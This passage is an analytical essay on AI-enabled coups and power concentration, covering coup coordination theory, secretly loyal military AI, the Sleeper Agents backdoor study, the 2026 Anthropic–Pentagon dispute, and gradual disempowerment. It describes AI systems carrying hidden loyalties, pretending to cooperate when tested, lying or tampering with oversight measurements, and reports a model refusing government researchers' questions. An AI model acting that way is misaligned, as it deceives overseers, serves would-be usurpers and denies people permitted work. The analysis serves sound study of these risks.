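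Carvalho also mentions the samurai, who lost their position in Japan after the Meiji restoration, when conscripted peasants with rifles and artillery could beat the best swordsmen. Rifles made the Japanese state depend on large numbers of ordinary recruits. Autonomous weapons could instead make a state depend on a few people who control the software.

### Coups as a problem of coordination

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how much a coup depends on other people's cooperation. For his book *Seizing Power* (2014), he compiled data on 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, roughly half of which succeeded. He also spent about 300 hours interviewing coup participants, mainly in Ghana.

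Singh argues that a coup works more like a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else does, than like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, in which officers back the side they prefer. Most officers care more about ending up on the winning side than about which side that is, and they badly want to avoid a fight within their own army, so each tries to guess what the rest will do.

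Suppose an officer would lose as much by joining a coup that fails as by resisting one that succeeds. He should then join if he thinks the coup has more than a 50% chance of succeeding. If every officer puts the chance at 45%, nobody joins and the coup fails. If a confident broadcast raises every officer's estimate to 55%, they all join and the coup succeeds, even though the plotters have gained no troops or weapons. This is why plotters hurry to capture radio and television stations and announce that they have already won.

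Rank matters for the same reason. Generals can call meetings and use the chain of command to persuade other officers that the outcome is settled, while sergeants usually have to start by seizing something. In Singh's data, coups led from the top of the armed forces succeeded about two-thirds of the time, compared with about two-fifths for those led by middle-ranking officers and less than a third for those led from the lowest ranks.

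Robots that obeyed a plotter would support the coup from the start, whoever seemed to be winning. Human officers who knew this would think the coup more likely to succeed, so even a small force of robots might bring a much larger human army over to the plotters' side. But robots that reliably refused unlawful orders would have the opposite effect, because plotters couldn't win them over with a broadcast. In Singh's model, automation can make coups either easier or harder, depending on whose orders the machines follow.

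### Soldiers who refused

In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle went on the radio and forbade soldiers to obey them. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, many refused to cooperate with the generals, and the coup collapsed within days.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow. They needed people to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused. The coup failed on its third day.

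South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to vote the decree down about two and a half hours after he declared it. The Constitutional Court later credited the citizens who had resisted, and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

An officer's refusal to obey doesn't always prevent a crackdown. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army jailed him and put other officers in charge, and soldiers killed at least several hundred people.

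These cases are famous partly because somebody refused, so they don't show how often soldiers refuse orders. Singh's data doesn't show that either, because it counts coup attempts rather than orders. But the cases do show what loyal machines would have to replace. The Moscow plotters lacked a force willing to capture one building. A few hundred armed robots might have captured it in a night. The generals in Algiers needed an army that could hold a large territory, which would have taken far more machines.

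### Three ways to get loyal machines

Forethought identifies three features of advanced AI that would make coups more likely. Advanced AI here means AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

A leader could have AI built to obey him alone. A powerful head of state might insist that military AI put his commands first, whatever the law required. According to the paper, armed forces will probably be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but competition with rivals could easily rush them into adopting these weapons, as it does in Cotra's argument about military dependence.

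A leader might not need armed robots at first. AI systems loyal to the leader could watch opponents, censor the news, write propaganda and decide whom to prosecute, replacing government officials who might leak orders or refuse to sign them. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* adds that such a leader might have won office in a fair election.

AI could also have a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve the law or the public but works for someone else. "AI-Enabled Coups" argues that the greatest danger comes from the heads of AI projects, especially if AI has already replaced most of their staff. A chief executive could tell the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into the one after it, and eventually an army might buy the result without anyone but him knowing about the loyalty.

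Some evidence suggests that developers could hide behaviour in this way. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to write safe computer code when its instructions said the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when they said it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. But the researchers had planted only one response to one trigger. A secretly loyal army would need to recognise the right moment by itself, in circumstances its makers might not have foreseen, and to hide its loyalty during years of exercises.

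The last risk factor is that a few people could have AI that nobody else can use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems always exist first inside the companies that make them. A company might keep its best AI to itself, use it to build even better AI, and gain a great deal of power before anyone outside noticed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, many people believe that within a decade the leading projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems. The article notes for comparison that no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income.

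Exclusive access makes the other two problems worse. An executive with the best research AI could hide a loyalty so well that outside inspectors with weaker tools couldn't find it. A head of state could ask the same AI which generals to replace first and how to justify the changes legally.

### From loyal machines to a coup

Forethought sorts the paths to a coup into those that use military AI and those that use AI to help with a more familiar kind of power grab.

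A commander might order machines that obey him to seize the state. Machines secretly loyal to plotters might pass their tests, enter service and later turn on the government. Plotters with exclusive access to AI skilled at hacking could use it to take over the army's existing robots. Or they could design and build new weapons, with AI doing the work of engineers who might otherwise have reported them.

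Building a new arsenal would take factories, materials and time, and would be hard to hide. The other three paths use weapons that the state has already deployed, so the plotters need only control of the software. But they have to wait until the state has enough of these weapons, which may take many years if armed forces automate as slowly as Steckler expects.

The second group of scenarios does not require robots. An ordinary coup still depends on officers, but AI could help plotters choose whom to approach and what to broadcast. An elected leader could also remove the constraints on his office one at a time, using AI to search the constitution for weaknesses. In that case, soldiers keep obeying because each step looks legal, or close enough that nobody wants to be the first to object.

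### How automation helps to keep a plot secret

Replacing people also makes a plot easier to hide. Suppose each plotter has a chance r of exposing the plot before it begins, by informing on it, talking carelessly or getting caught, and that these risks are independent. The chance that a plot with n people stays secret is

(1 − r)^n.

With a 1% risk for each person, 100 plotters stay undetected 37% of the time, and 10 plotters 90% of the time.

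| Risk that each plotter exposes the plot | 10 plotters | 100 plotters | 500 plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never |

The percentages are only illustrations, and real risks aren't independent. Plotters usually approach their most trusted friends first, so the hundredth recruit probably poses a greater risk of exposure than the tenth, and large plots are even harder to hide than the formula implies. The police can also get one arrested plotter to name the others.

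AI systems used in a coup plot could expose it, as people could. If a plotter used a million copies of an AI system and each had a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the plot, it would stay secret only 37% of the time, the same as with 100 people at 1% each. Copies also share the same training, so if one would report a coup when asked to help, the others probably would too. The plotter would have to find out whether they would report him without revealing the plot, perhaps by first asking about a coup in an invented country. A system that recognised the test could pretend to cooperate and report him later.

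Some plots also need less secrecy than others. For example, a president who openly gives himself control of the army's AI in the name of national security only has to hide his purpose.

### The November 2026 estimates

In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter carried probabilities for these outcomes from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

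The two riskiest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who allies with a leading AI company. Most of the total risk involves some head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government, which could see the danger and has the means to stop it.

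The 23% is not the chance of an AI-enabled coup. In the first of the two largest routes, the small group already runs a country that comes to dominate the others, so nobody has to overthrow a government. A dictator who used robots to seize a medium-sized country wouldn't count unless he went on to control everyone's future. A ruling committee of 30 people wouldn't count either.

The estimate also assumes that both conditions hold. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of that would get about 11 or 12% from this part of the argument, and would need a separate estimate for futures in which at least one fails. If AI didn't reliably obey, for example, plotters might lose control of their own army.

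nonplus says that the ranges around the numbers are wide, and that they mix gut estimates with a simple model. The model's inputs are themselves more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose contradictions in it, but it can't supply evidence that nobody has. The order of the routes is more informative than the total, because there is a reason for it that doesn't depend on exact numbers. A head of government already commands the enforcers and can buy loyal AI with public money, while a company leader starts with neither. Singh's results point the same way, since coups led from the top are the ones that most often succeed.

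### Running the country afterwards

Automated forces still need people to look after them. In 2011, the Los Angeles Times reported an Air Force estimate that keeping a Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took about 170 people. AI could take over the work of the pilots and video analysts in that count, but replacing the mechanics would require capable robots.

The machines' need for maintenance is unlikely to stop the coup itself, which may be over in a night, because recently serviced machines will usually work that long. Maintenance matters more in the following months. If 5% of the machines broke down each week and nobody repaired them, the new ruler would have about half of them left after three months.

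A ruler who used machines in place of soldiers could threaten the mechanics who maintained them, and there would be far fewer mechanics than soldiers in an army. But a frightened mechanic can still work slowly or leave a bolt loose, so the ruler would probably get more reliable machines by paying the mechanics well. He would then depend on a small, privileged staff, much as a Roman emperor depended on his guard, except that the mechanics would have no weapons of their own.

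A ruler also needs an economy. In March 1920, right-wing troops captured Berlin and installed a civil servant called Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The elected government fled and its supporters called a general strike. Transport, electricity and water stopped, officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. He gave up after four days, although his soldiers still controlled the capital.

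Forethought replies that AI workers might make strikes and civil disobedience useless. Kapp needed the officials and the bank mainly for paperwork, which AI could do. AI could do much less at the power stations and waterworks until there were robots that could run and repair them. Building enough robots to replace a national workforce would take years, even on Davidson and Hadshar's figures. A new ruler could therefore break a strike by clerks long before a strike by electricians.

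Even so, the delay before robots can replace human workers might not prevent a takeover. Many dictators have kept power for decades while depending completely on human workers, because few workers will risk striking alone. A ruler with loyal machines would only need to do as well as those dictators until his robots arrived. The need for workers is a better argument against a different claim in the report, that AI could give a new ruler an unusually stable grip on power and let him replace even his own supporters, since he couldn't do that on the first day.

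Legitimacy matters for similar reasons. While human police, workers and officials are still necessary, a ruler they accept will have a much easier time than one they regard as a criminal. An elected president who extends his powers step by step starts with that acceptance, unlike an unknown executive with a hijacked drone fleet. If machines eventually did all the work, a ruler could manage without legitimacy at home, though foreign governments might still treat him as an enemy.

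A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would still depend on whoever could change the machines' instructions. The engineers who maintain the AI, or a foreign intelligence service that broke in, could come close to changing whom the whole force obeys overnight by altering a file. Nobody can do that to a human army, though its soldiers can refuse orders. A careful ruler would want to control that access himself, but he might not understand the system well enough to know whether he did.

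### Rival forces and other safeguards

The most serious difficulty for plotters may be machines they do not control. Governments have long kept separate armies, police forces and presidential guards, partly so that no one commander could overthrow them. They could divide control of their AI systems in the same way.

Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces should buy their AI from several independent suppliers. It also recommends giving legislatures and courts access to advanced AI so that they can understand what the executive is doing. It says AI developers should write rules that forbid their systems to help with a coup, and have outsiders check the systems, training data and code for secret loyalties. The developers' security should be good enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with a model. 80,000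 Hours also suggests requiring several independent people to authorise certain uses of military AI.

Buying military machines from several suppliers can lower or raise the risk of a coup. Suppose there are three suppliers, each with an independent 10% chance of secretly controlling the machines it sells. The chance that all three are compromised is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is compromised is about 27%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. Dividing the contract makes a coup much less likely if the loyal machines would fight the disloyal ones and win, but more likely if a few battalions' worth of machines could capture the capital while everyone else hesitated. The safeguard therefore depends on loyal forces being strong enough to intervene and having clear orders to do so.

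A government can't easily regulate AI systems it doesn't know about. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies limit who may use their most powerful internal AI, set up a board to oversee it, and tell selected government agencies what it can do. They examined over 20 legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that the word "deploy" could in most cases cover a company's internal use of AI. Some existing and proposed laws might therefore already apply to such use, if regulators and courts chose to read them that way. These measures would help against an executive plotting to seize power, but a president with the same aim could benefit from what companies tell the government about their AI.

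In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argues for spreading AI as widely as possible. He regards concentrated power as the greatest risk and wants competing developers to use their AI systems to check each other's. He says he would reconsider if he came to think that a single AI model could pose a real risk of extinction. Wide access would make it harder for anyone to monopolize good strategic advice, and it would help more people detect an AI system's secret loyalty. It would do less about weapons, which most citizens won't own even with wide access to AI. If a newspaper's AI uncovered a plot, someone with troops or machines would still have to stop it.

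The older safeguards also depend on events happening slowly. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar agreed that people have centuries of experience with checks and balances, but doubted that institutions designed for human speeds would necessarily work when AI is acting. South Korea's legislators stopped martial law because they had two and a half hours to climb fences, get past reluctant soldiers and hold a vote. A cordon of robots that closed within ten minutes would probably have kept most of them out.

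## A government against an AI company

The estimate in Forethought's newsletter gave all the company-led routes together only about 8%, mainly because an AI company that tried to seize power would have to overcome its own government. In 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, fell out with the US military over two restrictions that Anthropic wanted to keep in a contract. Although Anthropic wasn't trying to seize power, the dispute is the closest there has been so far to a test of what a state can do to an AI developer that refuses its demands.

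### Two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what followed and sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

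In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

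These bans were only written terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, or alter or switch off a model once the department was running it. The department still objected to a company having any say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. He described this as giving Anthropic an approval role in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy.

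### The ultimatum

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

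In Schelling's terms, the ultimatum was coercion, and it failed. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He allowed agencies such as the Department of War a six-month phase-out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

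The formal designation came on 3 March, under two laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said they were "very close".

A threat that fails against its target may still influence onlookers. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors. More than a hundred of Anthropic's corporate customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it.

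It is less clear that other developers learned to drop their restrictions. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, but it says its contracts also forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the department accepted restrictions from OpenAI similar to those it had punished Anthropic for. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

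### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. In California, Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war (the United States was then fighting Iran), and sided with the military.

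On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had stretched a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use, and argued instead that the company might poison a future one. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

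On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains why the two courts could disagree. The majority didn't dispute that Anthropic had no bad motive, but read the second law as not requiring one. The department's reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation was enough. The evidence included an incident in which Claude had refused questions from researchers at a government agency. Lin had considered the same incident, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought the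 second law also required malice.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed only one designation to be upheld. The surviving designation keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain, but it doesn't revive Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later, arguing that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion first and found its reasons afterwards. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit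 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. No decision on the request had appeared by early December 2026.

### What the government used and what it held back

The government needed no soldiers for any of this, and it left its strongest legal powers unused.

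| Instrument | What the government did with it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing other suppliers | used it | lawful, in both courts' view |
| Order to all federal agencies to stop using Claude | issued it on 27 February | Lin barred most of the agencies in the case from enforcing it |
| Supply chain designation | made it under two laws | one struck down, one in force |
| Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | announced it on 27 February | struck down |
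| Defense Production Act | threatened it | unused |
| Civil and criminal penalties | threatened them | unused |
| Taking over the company | made no move to | unused |

The department could have gone no further than the first row of the table and wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, contrasts that option with the rarely used law the department chose.

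The Defense Production Act might have achieved less than it seems to. The department already had working copies of Claude that Anthropic couldn't switch off, so for those copies it needed only different wording in a contract. But people have to train new models, and as Schelling noted, brute force can't make people work. A government could threaten the engineers, but they might resign, or do the job badly in ways few officials could detect.

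### What leverage the company had

Anthropic's leverage was that the military wanted its product. Trump and Hegseth both announced that they were finished with the company, but gave the department up to six months to stop using it. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, adds that the military relied on Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

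This dependence didn't last. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the department was about to finish moving its classified work elsewhere, roughly seven months after the break. Hegseth was largely right when he told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors to choose from.

A simple inequality shows why the other vendors mattered so much. Suppose losing a supplier costs the state c for each month until it has a replacement, the replacement takes m months, and giving in would cost the state K. The state does better by giving in only if

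c × m > K.

With several rivals close behind Anthropic, the monthly cost would have lasted about seven months (m). If no rival could have matched Claude for two years, the total cost would have been more than three times as high.

Anthropic quickly regained leverage with its next model. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and offered access to government partners. Ten days later, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they might work together on it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Department of War, began using it around the same time. That was less than two months after Trump said the government would never do business with Anthropic again. In May, Michael described Mythos as a separate matter for the whole government, but on 20 November he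 still called the company a supply chain risk on CNBC.

The company also had other customers. It told the court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Yet it listed its shares on 19 November and, according to Adevărul, raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the maximum value of its military agreement. Raising that money doesn't prove it could have survived the measures in full, because Lin had suspended the ban on contractors within a month. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google do business with the military, and losing them could have cut Anthropic off from the chips and data centres it runs on.

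Anthropic's best protection was a judge, who is also part of the state. The executive obeyed her order for more than five months while it fought the case. A company whose government ignored the courts could rely only on its money, its skilled staff and any sympathy from officials and the public.

### Smith and Thompson on rival powers

The economics writer Noah Smith discussed the dispute in early March 2026 in the Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He saw an inevitable conflict between the corporation and the nation-state, which must keep a monopoly on the use of force. This view is close to Weber's definition of the state, but it also counts AI as a weapon.

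Smith relies on Ben Thompson's essay "Anthropic and Alignment", from the newsletter Stratechery. Part of Thompson's argument is that Amodei shouldn't decide how the country uses its military capabilities, because nobody elected him, while voters did elect the president, who oversees the military.

The rest of the argument is about power, and doesn't depend on the government being democratic. Amodei has compared AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. He grants that today's AI is nowhere near rivalling the military. But if AI is heading that way, as Amodei argues, then in Thompson's view Anthropic is building a rival base of power, and the government can't be expected to leave it alone. Thompson calls the choice "quite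 binary", and one option is for the company to accept a subservient position.

Alex Karp, who runs the military contractor Palantir, warned the technology industry that if companies took people's office jobs and also defied the military, the government would nationalise their technology.

Dean Ball, whom Smith also quotes, accepts part of Thompson's first argument. He thinks the military probably shouldn't agree to let a company set policy through a contract. But it had agreed, under two presidents, and he thinks the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why. In his view, by threatening to ruin the company instead, the government signaled to every investor in the country that their property was safe only until the government wanted it.

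The dispute is weaker evidence for Thompson's second argument than it first appears. The government punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, but did not stop it from becoming a rival. Anthropic could still train larger models and raise more money in a share listing than any company had before. A government that saw a private nuclear power in the making would instead restrict what the company could build and secure the results for itself. The case does show that the government would take drastic measures over something far smaller than a challenge to its army, but not whether it would recognise such a challenge in time.

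### Cotra's argument from a fast lead

The Pentagon could replace Claude because the leading AI companies have been within a few months of each other. Cotra thinks the government might not always have that option, because if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of the same few months could become an enormous gap in ability.

Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every year. A company three months ahead of its rival then has AI that scores about 19% higher. If the measure doubles every month, the same three-month lead means a score eight times as high. AI ability has no agreed unit, so these figures only illustrate how faster progress widens the gap.

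Cotra expects armies and police to come to depend on AI for defence. If one company then had a large enough lead, only that company's AI would be good enough to defend against itself, and people would have to rely on "Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the company sold its AI to the government but had trained it to obey the chief executive, the government would be like a state staffed by foreign double agents. The company might instead keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

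In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael expressed a similar fear of double agents. He wrote that the department would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile party, perhaps with hidden biases. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned anything like this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. The problem still applies to all of these models, because a buyer can't easily tell what a developer has trained into them.

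A company that chose to build weapons would face the material constraints already described. Cotra's scenario therefore requires either weapons that a company can make quickly and in secret, or a government that already depends on the company too heavily to act against it.

She proposes that the law require companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally, so that none could keep a large private lead. It would also require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to check both requirements. She is doubtful about trying to keep several companies level, because a closer race leaves less time to make AI safe, and nobody could keep them exactly level anyway.

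Anthropic first offered its Mythos model for defensive security work instead of putting it on general sale. A compulsory-sales rule like Cotra's would have forced the company either to sell the model to everyone, including criminals, or to stop using it.

Law-abiding AI would help against a disloyal chief executive, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute with the Pentagon. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses, and Amodei objected that the law allowed too much surveillance, so a model that only obeyed the law would have allowed the surveillance he objected to.

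The commenter Linch thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might then control which models companies release and what values they train into them, which Linch also finds worrying. In February, Hegseth considered compelling Anthropic to work for the military, which gives the prediction some support. In January he had ordered that every AI contract his department signed must allow any lawful use, which gave the government more control without ownership. But by December the government had not taken over any leading developer, and a court had stopped its broadest measures against one.

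Nationalisation would address the danger Cotra describes by giving the company's AI to a head of government, but heads of government account for most of the risk in the Forethought newsletter's estimate.

### The East India Company

A private company has had a larger army than its own country before. Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. After its victory at Plassey in 1757 it became the real power in Bengal, and from 1765 it collected the province's taxes, which helped pay for more soldiers. By a common estimate, it had about 260,000 soldiers in 1803, roughly twice as many as the British army. Most were Indians serving under British officers.

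The British state nevertheless took control of the company without fighting it. In 1773, when the company was close to bankruptcy, Parliament lent it money and began to regulate it. A 1784 law put its political decisions under a government board. Parliament ended most of its trading monopoly in India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. In 1857 many of the soldiers in its Bengal army rebelled, and the company needed British regiments to help defeat them. The next year Parliament transferred its territory and forces to the Crown. Some of the company's European soldiers protested the transfer and thousands took their discharge, but none fought to keep the company in power.

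This history supports the view that a company can't defy a state just by having more soldiers. The directors and shareholders lived in Britain, held their property under British law, and needed Parliament to renew the company's charter. The officers were British subjects with families in Britain. An AI company in California is similarly exposed, because its executives, its engineers and many of its data centres are within reach of American police.

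The history of the East India Company gives much less support to Thompson's claim that a state won't tolerate a private power able to rival it. Britain let the company keep an army for a century after Plassey, because the company was useful and its army was far away. The company also overpowered nations, though not Britain itself. Parliament could have ended the company's rule in Bengal, but that did little for the people living under it. Citizens of countries without a leading AI developer might be in a similar position.

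The comparison with the East India Company fails where Cotra's argument is strongest. The company's soldiers were people who could mutiny, and no British minister depended on them to defend London. An AI company might control machines that don't mutiny, and sell its own government the systems it relies on for defense. The East India Company also never improved its weapons so fast that Britain couldn't match them. Parliament took away the company's army 85 years after passing its first major law to regulate it, whereas in Cotra's scenario an AI company could gain a decisive lead within months.

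## Losing influence without any use of force

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humanity could lose control without anyone trying to take it. This would not require getting past people with weapons, as a general, a chief executive or a misaligned AI that wants to rule must do. Companies, governments and ordinary people hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. Eventually, institutions run without people, and people can no longer influence them. The AI systems don't have to plot together, and each may do exactly what its owner asks.

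In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the "gradual" process might take only a few years. He thinks the argument for gradual disempowerment is even stronger than its authors claim.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. All three have also needed human labour and thought to function, which has limited how far they could drift from what people want. This second reason, they argue, is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

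Companies need workers and have to pay them. Workers spend their wages, so companies make what people want. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink as a share of income, and ordinary people's wishes would have less effect on what companies produce. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) goes further and suggests that much of the economy could bypass human consumers, with companies selling energy, chips and robots to each other.

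Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that people would keep some influence as consumers, because they could boycott companies that help suppress dissent. But a boycott's strength depends on the incomes of the people who join it, so this influence would shrink along with wages.

Culture has depended on people because ideas, stories and customs existed in human minds. A custom that ruined everyone who followed it would tend to die out with them. AI systems can now write, compose and keep people company, so ideas could spread among machines, or compete for human attention, without benefiting anyone. This part of the theory is the hardest to test because nobody has a measure of whether a culture still serves its people that is comparable to the tax revenue figures in a government's budget.

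### What the state has needed

Dean Ball pointed out that workers' taxes pay for the state, so even a selfish government has a reason to build schools and roads. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented.

Mowshowitz doubts that tax matters so much. Many Americans pay no federal income tax and still vote. He thinks it matters more that the system needs people to turn up and do the work.

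The state has also needed soldiers and police to obey its orders, and their ability to refuse has been a check on its power. This check can disappear without anyone planning a coup. If an army replaced its soldiers with AI only to keep up with a neighbour's army, the government would no longer have to worry about what soldiers thought.

Officials are a less dramatic check on power. They can leak or delay orders, and a clerk can notice that a rule makes no sense for the family at the counter. Clerks also remember how the office works, which matters if a later government wants to change it. An AI system might apply the rules more accurately and consistently, but if it replaced all the clerks, there would be none left to resist a bad rule.

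The threat of revolt depends on all of these. A strike hurts a government that needs the strikers' labour, and a crowd threatens one whose soldiers might change sides. Mowshowitz thinks the paper should have said more about people's ability to rebel physically, which he expects to decline steadily. He notes that even dictators have had to keep their subjects alive and able to produce and fight.

Changes in one area can block attempts to fix problems in another. Suppose voters ask the government to protect human jobs. The companies that profit from replacing workers can spend part of that profit on lobbying and advertising against the plan. If they win, they replace more workers and have more to spend next time. The government also comes to depend on the companies' taxes, and voters who have grown attached to AI companions may oppose restrictions on those companions.

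### If people still command the army

The coercion objection looks especially strong here. In most takeover scenarios people have to defeat an enemy, but in this one they still own the companies, sit in parliament and command the army and police. If they dislike where things are going, they can pass a law and send officers to enforce it.

A reader gave the fullest statement of this objection in a forum discussion of the paper. The reader agreed that society probably cares about human interests partly because it depends on human labour, but argued that disaster would require at least one of three further conditions.

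1. AI systems lie seriously about what they are doing, or tamper with the measurements people use to check them.
2. A powerful society gives AI systems strong rights, especially to own property, before anyone is confident that they share human values.
3. A world war, or something close to it, makes people willing to risk everything.

If none of these holds, the reader argued, owners would know what their AI was doing and could redirect it, and politicians could change any system with obviously bad results. The reader asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues of AI gods. The reader also wanted a concrete story in which power ends up with AI systems rather than shareholders, dictators or corrupt officials. Without one, the reader thought some people would probably become extremely powerful while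 the rest lost out.

These conditions aren't remote. The reader put the chance of deliberate deception by AI capable of replacing people at perhaps 20%, and thought there might be a 10% chance of serious lying even without it. But the reader argued that any of the three conditions would be dangerous in many other ways too, so it would be better to work on preventing them directly.

One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if none of the three conditions were fully met. Companies can do great harm by pursuing profit ruthlessly, even if they never tell an outright lie. AI systems might gain decision-making power without legal rights, because firms would find it profitable to let them decide. The author also argued that shareholders already know little about what their companies are doing, and that a chief executive who noticed a harmful practice might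 be unable to stop it if every competitor did the same.

The reader had a good answer to the point about owners. Shareholders are often ignorant, but companies still make them money, which is why people willingly buy shares. If AI ran the companies equally well, the shareholders would get very rich, and it isn't clear how they would then lose their purchasing power. The author's reply explains how most people could lose influence much better than it explains how everyone could.

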